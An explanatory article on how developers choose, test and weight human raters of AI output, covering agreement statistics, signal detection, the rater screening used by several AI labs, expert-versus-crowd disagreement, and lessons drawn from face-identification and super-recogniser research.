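# Choosing, testing and weighting human raters of AI output when their skill varies widely

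## What makes one rater better than another?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn language and much general knowledge by predicting text. Developers then use human judgments of a model's writing to help shape its behaviour and test whether it is safe. A rater is a person who makes these judgments, and an AI judge is a model that does the same job. Developers recruit many raters through crowdsourcing sites or data companies, often for short projects, and one rater may make several times as many mistakes as another on the same material. To choose among raters, test them or combine their votes, a developer has to know what counts as a mistake, which depends on the job and the kind of question.

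### Two rating jobs

Raters often compare two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source. Records of such choices are called preference data. Raters often also mark how strong their preference is. Lambert's book of the same title describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, though developers commonly train only on the direction of the choice.

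Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A rater's mistake adds a comparison that favours the worse response to the training data. As Lambert points out, even a correct choice shows only that one response is better than the other, and both may be wrong.

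The other job belongs to red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model with hostile prompts to find out whether it will produce something harmful. The red-team verdict is the decision about whether each response counts as a harmful failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which someone asks a model for a fake news story. The model replies with an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and adds that the story is untrue. A simple check for refusal phrases would count the attack as a success because the model did not refuse, but a human reader may think that the joke could not plausibly harm anyone. Some practitioners who took part in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were unsure whether a response is harmful as soon as the model engages with a harmful request, or only when the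 information is accurate and usable. Reviewers had already disagreed in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), where they scored the success of attacks on a five-point scale and their agreement was poor to fair.

### Three kinds of question

Some questions have answers that can be checked now, such as who the president of South Africa is. For these, a developer can assemble an answer key, meaning trusted correct answers to a set of test items, and score each rater against it.

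A rater's choice between two forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known. Suppose two responses, written in March, give different probabilities that a central bank will cut its interest rate by June. Anyone can check the rater's choice by July, but a single outcome reveals little about a rater who preferred a forecast of 60% to one of 40%, so a fair score needs many such questions.

For tone or offensiveness, there may never be an answer key. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks with one truth for everybody from tasks in which each rater has their own. In its example, two people read the sentence "You're being ridiculous." One always calls it offensive, the other never does, and neither has made a mistake. Raters can still make mistakes by their own standards on such a task. For example, a rater who finds sarcasm offensive may miss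 it in "Whatever you say, boss." But no test of skill can settle whose standard should prevail, because that is a dispute about values.

The choice between these two notions of truth changes how much raters appear to differ. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four raters had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. When the consensus label served as the truth, errors varied mainly with the item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, against 0.30 between raters). When the truth was whatever each rater still endorsed two months later, errors in the same dataset varied mainly with the rater (1.19, against 0.05 between items). Four raters are too few to estimate how much raters differ in general.

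Real rating tasks mix these kinds of judgment. A response about an election may contain a wrong date, a forecast and a condescending tone, and the rater gives a single verdict on all three. In a red-team verdict, whether a piece of malicious code would run is a matter of fact, but the lab has to choose how much danger counts as harm. Once the lab has written down that threshold, a rater can apply it correctly or incorrectly.

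### Accuracy, agreement, consistency and severity

Accuracy, the share of items on which a rater gives the correct answer, is the most direct measure of skill, but percentages near the top of the scale make large differences look small. A rater with 75% accuracy makes five times as many errors as one with 95% accuracy, or 250 rather than 50 in 1,000 comparisons. Since a coin would get half of all two-way comparisons right, the 75% rater is only midway between guessing and perfection. A "several-fold" difference between raters means the ratio of their error rates. The more accurate rater's work is not necessarily worth five times as much. If mistakes fall at random and each one cancels a correct comparison, the 95% rater leaves a net 900 correct comparisons per 1,000 and the 75% rater leaves 500.

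Without an answer key, developers often fall back on agreement, which is how often raters give the same answer. Two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at, so statisticians correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater had answered at their usual rates without reading the item. The correction can be drastic. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual criticisms in peer reviews were correct. On 568 criticisms by human reviewers, pairs of judges agreed 84.7% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.12; working backwards, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 83%. On criticisms by AI reviewers the raw figure was barely higher, at 87.6%, and kappa was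 0.47. Kappa can also be too harsh, because when one answer dominates there is little room left above chance. Gwet's AC1, a rival correction, came to 0.81 and 0.84 for the same two sets.

Raters can agree closely without rating well, because they may share a misconception or struggle with the same bad question. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models scored social media comments for hate speech. The models agreed well on the question about violence, but their answers showed that its response options did not work as an ordered scale.

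Consistency over time is whether a rater gives the same answer when the same item comes back. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT, then repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). This included 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one response much better, and 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but these raters were inconsistent even when judging what they themselves would like to read.

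A rater may be consistent and still be wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, treat stability as one sign of a real preference, but note that someone can consistently read "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else. Radiologists also have stable individual biases, and they agree with themselves more than with one another, according to *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images*.

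Severity is how harshly or leniently a rater tends to judge, which is separate from how well they tell cases apart. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) re-analysed the scores that 15 raters gave to news summaries in an OpenAI dataset. Most raters were near the middle, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Correcting for this changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries. Correlations do not reveal severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges marked 977 Brazilian exam essays. Their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Averaging repeated markings by the same judge made its scores more consistent but not more accurate.

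### Equal accuracy, opposite mistakes

In a yes-or-no verdict, severity is the threshold for how bad a response must look before the rater flags it. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from skill using two rates. The hit rate is the share of harmful responses that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that the rater flags.

Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, explain the method with a toy example from linguistics whose numbers work just as well for red-team verdicts. Suppose 25 of 50 responses are harmful, and one rater flags 20 of the harmful responses and 10 of the harmless ones. The second column of the table adds a rater who is more reluctant to flag responses.

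| | Quick to flag | Slow to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 20 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 10 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Hit rate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |

Each rater makes 15 mistakes. The quick one misses 5 harmful responses and raises 10 false alarms, while the slow one misses 10 and raises 5. The last two rows are calculated by converting each rate into a position on the normal curve, written z. Discrimination is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and the threshold is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. The formulas assume that each response gives the rater a noisy impression of how harmful it is. d′ measures how far apart the impressions of harmful and harmless responses are on average, and c marks the point above which the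 rater flags a response. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so a rater needs better discrimination to reduce both.

*Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature* shows the same thing with real cases. Three radiologists judged whether 604 lymph nodes were malignant, and laboratory examination established the correct answers. The junior reader was right 60.1% of the time and the mid-career reader 63.2%. The junior reader caught 37% of the malignant nodes and wrongly flagged 16% of the benign ones, while the mid-career reader caught 55% and wrongly flagged 29%. Those rates give d′ values of 0.66 and 0.70, so the two were almost equally good at telling malignant nodes from benign ones but used different thresholds. The senior reader's d′ was about 1.4, twice as high. This reader wrongly flagged only 5% of the benign nodes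 but missed 61% of the malignant ones. If misses mattered most, the senior reader would have been a worse choice than the mid-career reader, unless asked to use a lower threshold.

Overall accuracy is most misleading when harmful cases are rare. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), an automated grader was right in more than 93% of 5,000 decisions, but it found fewer than half of the 146 harmful cases. It made 329 errors, while a grader that flagged nothing would have made only 146.

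Where the threshold ought to lie depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formula to people who check AI-assisted work. Counting only the costs of mistakes, and carried over to red-teaming, the rule is to flag a response when the evidence for harm outweighs the evidence against it by at least this ratio:

(harmless share / harmful share) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

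If one response in ten is harmful and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold likelihood ratio is 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the rater should flag a response when the evidence in it is more likely to appear in a harmful response than in a harmless one. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people can move their thresholds when the rewards and penalties change. A lab can therefore get raters to flag more or less by telling them to, but it can't improve their ability to tell harmful responses from harmless ones that way.

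An unusual threshold, though, can be a sensible response to low skill rather than a fault to correct. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises work by the economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, who studied 5.5 million chest X-rays that hospitals had assigned to radiologists almost at random. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists had differed only in threshold. The economists' explanation is that radiologists consider a miss much worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones flag more patients to compensate. In simulations, imposing one threshold on everybody made outcomes worse, while raising the skill of the weakest quarter made them much better.

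### Where skill comes from

A rater who is good at one task may be poor at another. While labelling responses, Wan and colleagues found that an annotator with programming experience could tell whether a code snippet would work, but might find a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. Chew and colleagues distinguish such lasting gaps from passing lapses. In their examples, a rater without medical knowledge marks a true statement about vitamin D as false both times, while another rater knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is but gets it wrong once, as a tired person might.

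Training can close some lasting gaps between raters. Educational testing companies rely on large pools of highly trained raters, many of them career raters, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large differences in severity within those pools. Practice and effort probably matter too. Among the radiologists, those who read more X-rays tended to be more skilled. The more skilled also wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them. The economists suggest from this that effort, as well as talent, contributes to skill.

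Bonuses may not increase that effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected AI-suggested labels, bonuses for top performers made no meaningful difference. Accuracy was more clearly related to attitudes. People who were less fond of AI left fewer of its mistakes uncorrected, although more than half of the annotators had not answered the survey about attitudes. An error rate alone does not identify the cause, because ignorance, haste and poor discernment can all produce the same 25%, and training will help with only some of them.

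## How much do raters of AI output differ, and how do labs choose them?

The best-known accounts of rating projects report how often raters agreed with each other or with the developer's own researchers. They give no error rates for individual raters, because the developers had no answer key for most of the material. If two raters with the same accuracy p compare pairs of responses and make mistakes independently, they will agree on a share p² + (1 − p)² of the pairs.

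In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Two equally skilled groups would agree this often if each were right about 75% of the time. But the agreement rate would be the same if the researchers were right 95% of the time and the crowdworkers only 64%, in which case the crowdworkers would have made seven times as many mistakes. Some of the disagreement may also have come from different tastes.

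### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta screened raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates came from the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They flagged prompts and responses likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as sexual, violent or political material, and ranked several responses to the same prompt by quality. They also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7. OpenAI wanted a team with broad coverage but could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they thought they could recognise sensitive speech. It looked for 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging and ranking and a writing score of 6, but it treated these as soft cutoffs and used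 judgment to make the final choice.

The agreement tests select people who judge as OpenAI's researchers would. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this role "extension", because raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers' answer is correct by definition on a question of house style, such as how crude a joke may be, but it may be wrong on a question of fact. A candidate who noticed a false claim that the researchers had missed would lose a mark.

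The screened raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group that OpenAI hired from the same companies without screening. Neither figure measures accuracy, and OpenAI had designed the screening mainly to find people who were alert to sensitive content.

Anthropic chose not to use an agreement test. Its researchers guessed that crowdworkers who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also be better judges of its answers, and writing was easier to check than judgment. They invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. About 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers listed those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as good value as a smaller, more carefully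 checked dataset.

The researchers calculated the 63% figure in a later check and called it poor compared with similar projects. They report no comparison between the labels of good and bad writers, so their guess went untested. Part of the gap may be due to a lack of fact-checking. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to do much of it, and they often preferred responses with broken web addresses. The largest reward model trained on their choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because training on many labels evens out some individual mistakes. However, the researchers suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample.

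Meta used a more formal selection process for Llama 2 in 2023. Candidates took four tests, which covered language skills, sensitive topics, grading and ranking responses, and writing responses. One test had 31 questions, and candidates passed if they agreed with Meta's team on at least 27 (87%). This pass mark is comparable with OpenAI's 75% only if the questions were equally hard, and a weak candidate can pass such a short test by luck. Chalkidis (2025) points out in *Decoding Alignment* that Meta described the tests when discussing people who wrote example responses. The raters who supplied its preference data may never have taken them.

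Chalkidis read the public documents for six model families from five companies, the latest from August 2025, and found most of the information about raters in the early papers. OpenAI added nothing about how it selects raters after InstructGPT. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic states that several data-work platforms engage and manage the people who choose between responses. Chalkidis found nothing in the documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen about how the companies hired or prepared raters.

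### Keeping only the labels that agree

NVIDIA has described in unusual detail how it collected its HelpSteer datasets, which it uses to train reward models. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues used about 1,000 US-based raters through Scale AI. At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored the response, and the team kept the three scores closest together. Scale AI also removed the work of raters it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. In all, the two companies threw out about half of the annotations.

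NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

For helpfulness, kappa rose from an initial 0.465 to 0.706 after these measures. It reached 0.791 after the researchers dropped responses on which even the three closest scores were more than 2 points apart. Some of the rise may be real improvement, because NVIDIA and Scale AI also clarified the instructions, for example on how to score responses to unclear requests.

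A companion dataset shows how much filtering can raise measured agreement without any rater changing an answer. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked three to five people to compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is), with no option for a tie. Kappa for the raw labels was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three closest labels for each pair and discarded the pair if these still spanned more than 2 points. If four raters answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, and the pair would be discarded. This raised kappa to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

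Keeping only the closest labels would raise agreement even if nobody had read the responses. Suppose five people choose between two responses by tossing coins. At least three of them must make the same choice, so the three closest labels always agree perfectly, but they are right only half the time. If the five people are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the three closest labels still agree perfectly but are right 90% of the time. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's six-point scale, where five random labels need not include three equal ones, but filtering still raises agreement. The filter can also remove the best label, for example when four people overlook a bug in a piece of code and the fifth finds it.

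The performance of the resulting reward models is better evidence that the labels are good. RewardBench is a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, each with a response that the reward model should rate highest. A version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's 2022 data. But HelpSteer2 also had new prompts and responses from stronger models, so the improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone. NVIDIA's researchers later criticised RewardBench, partly because some of its harder items relied on GPT-4's judgment of which response was better.

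That criticism appears in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, which describes a project with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. The companies that supplied the raters required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for tasks in languages other than English, but had no such requirement for general questions. After the same kind of filtering, weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code, 0.857 for the other languages and 0.896 for general questions.

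Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement to a combination of strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. But the raters of general questions reached the same level of agreement without special credentials. We can't tell from these figures what the specialists' degrees added, because the specialists may have had harder material and the filter pushes every group's agreement towards the top of the scale.

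The choice of supplier may also matter. Scale AI's raters often called one response "better", while those from Translated, which supplied the language raters, more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the language prompts were easier, so the responses were closer in quality.

### What researchers leave out

Academic papers also give patchy information about who did the rating. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 natural language processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-checked sample, the model matched the agreed answers about as well as human annotators matched one another.

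The papers gave the recruitment method for 90.4% of tasks and some account of the annotators' expertise for 86.5%. They covered training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%. Papers that used human judgments to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that built a dataset. When details are missing, readers can't judge whether the annotators were suited to the task, though the researchers may have taken steps they didn't report. The true reporting rates may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

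Some red-teamers may choose raters without a set rule. Eight of the 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had people check at least some of their results, and most of those eight described no specific criterion for choosing them. One recruited on Mechanical Turk, and others relied on students or collaborators. Another described the evaluators as well-educated people with graduate degrees and good English. The Mechanical Turk user thought anonymous workers might rush through the task to earn more, but none of the others saw a significant drawback. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so large labs may choose raters differently.

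### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

If selection matters, different groups of raters should give different answers to the same questions. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this with MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, contrary to the assumption behind MultiPref that raters within a group do not vary.

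With only two raters in each group, a split vote has no majority, so the rule for breaking ties can decide the result. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all items, depending on the rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the rest one group called a tie. Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because raters within a group probably agree more often on easy items.

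MT-Bench, another set of comparisons between six models, gave a similar result. The researchers who ran it and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items. In MultiPref, the groups differed about as often when one model was much stronger as when the two were closely matched, so close contests don't explain the pattern.

Even so, experts and crowdworkers put the six models in exactly the same order, because many of their differences cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. Replacing one group with the other typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points. A swap depends on the difference between two models' shifts, which had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If shifts follow a normal curve, two models whose win rates are g points apart will change places with probability

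q = Φ(−g / 2.6)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The closest pair were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. For K evenly spaced models, the chance that at least one neighbouring pair swaps is roughly 1 − (1 − q)^(K−1), which climbs quickly as the ranking grows.

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|---|
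| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

Jha obtained the same 28% for six models by resampling the actual items. The results for larger rankings are extrapolations that assume each model's shift is independent of the others. Models in public rankings are often closer together than this, which would make swaps more likely.

This cancelling helps less for anyone who uses the individual labels. Jha expects reward models to absorb some of the disagreement but did not train one. All three AI judges he tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer could therefore make its AI judge look better by comparing it with crowdworkers instead of experts.

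### What a credential shows

MultiPref has no answer key, so the 9.2% can't be read as a measure of the crowdworkers' mistakes. Chance errors could produce the same figure even if the two groups were equally good. Ignoring ties, if every rater, expert or not, were right 82% of the time and erred independently, two raters who agreed would both be wrong about 5% of the time. Two agreeing pairs would then contradict each other on about 9% of items.

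The experts may still have been more accurate. They may also have wanted different things from a response, as when a specialist values a technical detail that a layperson finds tiresome. The AI judges' ratings can't show whether either explanation is right, because the judges may have learned crowdworkers' preferences during training. Jha raises this possibility but could not test it.

A degree or a job in software shows that someone has had the chance to learn a subject, which matters because a rater who can't read code is unlikely to find a bug in it. But the credential doesn't show that the rater reads carefully or notices errors in confident prose. Experts also disagree with each other. The two experts who rated each MultiPref item gave different labels about half the time, so a lab that hired only one of them would often have received a different label from the other. To find out what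 the credential adds, a lab would have to give experts and crowdworkers the same items with checked answers and compare their error rates.

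## What does face identification show about selecting people by test?

Psychologists have spent years measuring how well people can tell whether two photographs show the same person. The researchers know who is in each photograph, so they can mark each answer right or wrong. Scores range from chance to perfect. Dunn, Summersby and colleagues (2020), in *UNSW Face Test*, describe the ability as stable, highly heritable and separate from general intelligence.

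Job experience often makes little difference to how accurately people match faces. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) reports that bank tellers, security staff, passport officers and police officers do about as well as students. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which experienced passport officers got half their decisions wrong on a simulation of their own work. One likely reason experience doesn't help more is that officers seldom find out when they have let an impostor through. Experience may also do little for raters of AI output if nobody tells them which of their judgments were wrong.

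### Screening a police force

The New South Wales Police Force in Australia invited about 17,000 staff to take three online tests, and about 1,650 finished them all. In the long form of the Cambridge Face Memory Test, people learn unfamiliar faces and then pick them out from sets of three. In the short form of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, people see 40 pairs of photographs and say whether each pair shows one person or two. The UNSW Face Test, from the University of New South Wales, combines a memory task with sorting photographs by identity.

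Dunn, Towler and colleagues looked for super-recognisers, people who score near the top of the population on such tests. They compared two selection rules based on published norms. The strict rule required a score at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm on every test. The weak rule required only the average across the three tests to be that high, so a very high score on one test could make up for a lower one on another. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the norms.

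| Test | Average score (standard deviation) | 1.7 SD above average | 3 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge memory test, long form | 69.6% (11.5) | 89% | 104%, impossible |
| Glasgow matching test, short form | 81.3% (9.7) | 98% | 110%, impossible |
| UNSW Face Test | 58.9% (5.8) | 69% | 76% |

Only 15 people (0.9%) met the strict rule, and 11 of them came to the laboratory for ten follow-up tests. Those 15 and another 39 met the weak rule, and 27 of the 39 came. The weak group therefore had 38 members, including the 11 from the strict group.

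In one follow-up test, based on the work of passport offices, people saw a target face above eight similar faces chosen by facial recognition software. They had to find the target or say it was absent. The strict group averaged 73.4% and the weak group 65.4%. The weak group includes the strict one, so this gap understates the difference between people who met the strict rule and those who met only the weak one. If all 38 people in the weak group took this test, the 27 who met only the weak rule averaged about 62%.

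On the follow-up face identification tests, the weak group scored about 20 percentage points above university students and the strict group about 25. Everyone in the strict group did substantially better than the average student, but individual results in the weak group varied widely. When the researchers applied the 1.7 cut-off again, separately to memory and to matching, 10 of the 38 passed on both, 14 on matching alone and two on memory alone. The other 12 (32%) passed on neither, partly because luck usually contributes to a very high first score. Nobody got every item right on the hardest matching tests, even with unlimited time.

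### How much of the gain comes from selection?

Comparison with students may have made the super-recognisers look better than they were. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, point out that people in comparison groups get their course credit or payment whatever they score, while hundreds of would-be super-recognisers have contacted their laboratory hoping for a job or recognition. Motivation may explain why the police staff as a whole beat the norms by 8 points on the Glasgow test, which has no time limit, but were close to the norms on two screening tests.

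Balsdon and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting from a single group of 114 students and comparing those selected with the whole group. The students took several tests and returned a week later to check passport photographs against possible matches. Those who had averaged at least one standard deviation above the mean on the first day's face tests were right 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.5% for everyone. The selected students therefore made a quarter fewer errors, but the gain was much smaller than in the police study, and many of them still did worse than the overall average.

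The best predictor of the second week's score was the score on the same passport task a week earlier with different faces, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was 0.46 for the Glasgow test and 0.41 for the basic Cambridge test. A questionnaire about people's own face recognition predicted the second week's score about as well as the Cambridge test.

Ramon, Bobak and White (2019), in *Super-recognizers*, estimate what selection would achieve if a laboratory test had a correlation of 0.5 with performance at work. Choosing people more than one standard deviation above average would raise accuracy by about 8 percentage points, for example from 75% to 83%, and a cut-off of two would raise it by about 12. The calculation multiplies three things:

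gain = (correlation between test and job) × (average lead of those selected, in standard deviations) × (standard deviation of accuracy on the job)

If test scores are normally distributed, people above the lower cut-off score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and people above the higher one about 2.4. If accuracy on the job has a standard deviation of 10 points, selecting at these cut-offs raises average accuracy by 8 and 12 points respectively. A better test increases these gains, but if workers hardly differ on the job, even a perfect test will improve accuracy little.

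A stricter cut-off is useful only if the test can distinguish among the best people. Super-recognisers often score at or near 100% on the older tests, so Dunn, Summersby and colleagues made the UNSW Face Test very difficult. In the first half, people study 20 faces for five seconds each, then decide whether each of 40 new photographs shows one of them. In the second half, they memorise one face at a time and sort four photographs by whether they show that person. The average score is only 9 points above guessing, and the best of more than 23,000 online attempts was 93.3%.

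Among 836 people who took all three tests, those selected with stricter cut-offs on the UNSW test did better on the other two. Stricter cut-offs on the Cambridge test brought no such improvement, and those on the Glasgow test brought only a moderate one. The UNSW test is still an imperfect measure. Bate and colleagues list a correlation of 0.59 between people's UNSW scores on two occasions, and of only 0.31 between UNSW and Cambridge scores.

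The adverts and news stories that recruited people for the online tests also attracted good candidates. In two online samples, 9% and 16% of people scored more than two standard deviations above the norm, compared with the 2% or 3% expected in the general population.

### The skill transfers only in part

Dunn, Towler and colleagues also tested the police super-recognisers on other tasks. The weak group beat students by 23 percentage points at matching photographs that showed only faces, and by 13 points when the photographs showed only bodies. On a version of the UNSW test with houses instead of faces, the group scored 80.9% and students 68.4%, so part of the advantage seems to be a general skill at comparing images.

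The super-recognisers' advantage did not extend to remembering where they had seen someone. Both groups studied 20 faces, each in front of a different scene, and later saw them again among strangers. The super-recognisers recognised 64% of the studied faces and the students 50%. But when asked whether a face they recognised was in its original scene, the super-recognisers were right 63.7% of the time and the students 62.9%. A police officer might therefore recognise a suspect from CCTV footage without realising that the suspect works at the local coffee shop.

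### Super-recognisers and trained examiners

Forensic facial examiners are trained specialists who compare photographs for the police and courts. Researchers often compare examiners with super-recognisers using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone gives a matching pair of photographs a higher "same person" rating than a non-matching pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

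When each pair of faces stayed on screen for two seconds, the police super-recognisers did better than examiners, with AUCs of 0.91 for the strict group and 0.88 for the weak group. With 30 seconds, they reached 0.95 and 0.94, and neither group differed significantly from the examiners. Turning the faces upside down in the two-second test lowered the super-recognisers' performance more than the examiners'. That fits earlier evidence that examiners rely more on comparing individual features, which takes time.

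Examiners normally have days or weeks for a case. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave them three months to compare 20 difficult pairs of faces with their usual tools. The examiners' median AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for super-recognisers, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but do not specialise in faces, and 0.68 for students. The difference between examiners and super-recognisers was not statistically significant. Job title was a useful guide to a group's average but did not guarantee any one person's accuracy. At least one examiner scored below the median student, while at least one super-recogniser and at least one fingerprint examiner had perfect scores.

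The two kinds of expert also express their judgments differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole seven-point scale, while super-recognisers mostly gave the confident ratings at either end. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers decided quickly and tended to answer "same person", whereas examiners were slower and favoured neither answer. But Phillips and colleagues found that super-recognisers were more likely than examiners to say confidently that two photographs of one person showed different people, so the direction of the bias may depend on the test.

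People with a talent for faces may be more likely to become examiners, so examiners' results don't prove that their training works. To separate the effect of training from that of talent, researchers need to test people before and after training, or train some and leave others untrained. Dunn, Towler and colleagues cite research that followed fingerprint trainees over time. The trainees improved with training and experience, and those who were better at the start tended to be better later. The police researchers knew of no such study for forensic work with faces.

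### Pooling judgments

White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, combined answers that 300 people had given on the long form of the Glasgow test. Individuals were right 89.9% of the time on average, while the majority verdict of 32 people was right 99.2% of the time. Pooling also helped 47 weak performers, who had each scored below 83%. Groups of eight or more of them averaged 85.4%, better than the best of the 47 alone.

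Pairs of people, however, did worse than individuals. When two people disagreed there was no majority, and the researchers counted every tie as "same". In a second experiment, 30 students rated how similar the two faces in each pair were from 1 to 7, and White and colleagues averaged the ratings. Two people then did better than one, with an AUC of 0.949 compared with 0.907, because the average kept some information about how sure each person was.

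Balsdon and colleagues measured the effects of pooling and selection on the same passport task. Averaging the answers of three unselected students raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.941, and averaging those of three selected students raised it to 0.963. Pooling improved accuracy more than selection did, but selection still added to the gain. Increasing the group size beyond eight helped little.

Some teams did better than their members' individual scores predicted, and tended to do so again a week later. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used d′, the measure of discrimination that ignores thresholds. They suggest that averaging balances someone who says "match" too readily against someone who says it too rarely. They found no sign that the better teams did well because their members looked at faces in different ways.

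Phillips and colleagues' test gave a different answer about whether selection or pooling matters more.

| Group | People tested | Median AUC alone | Median AUC when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.00 with four people |
| Facial reviewers, trained for quicker checks | 30 | 0.87 | 0.98 with ten |
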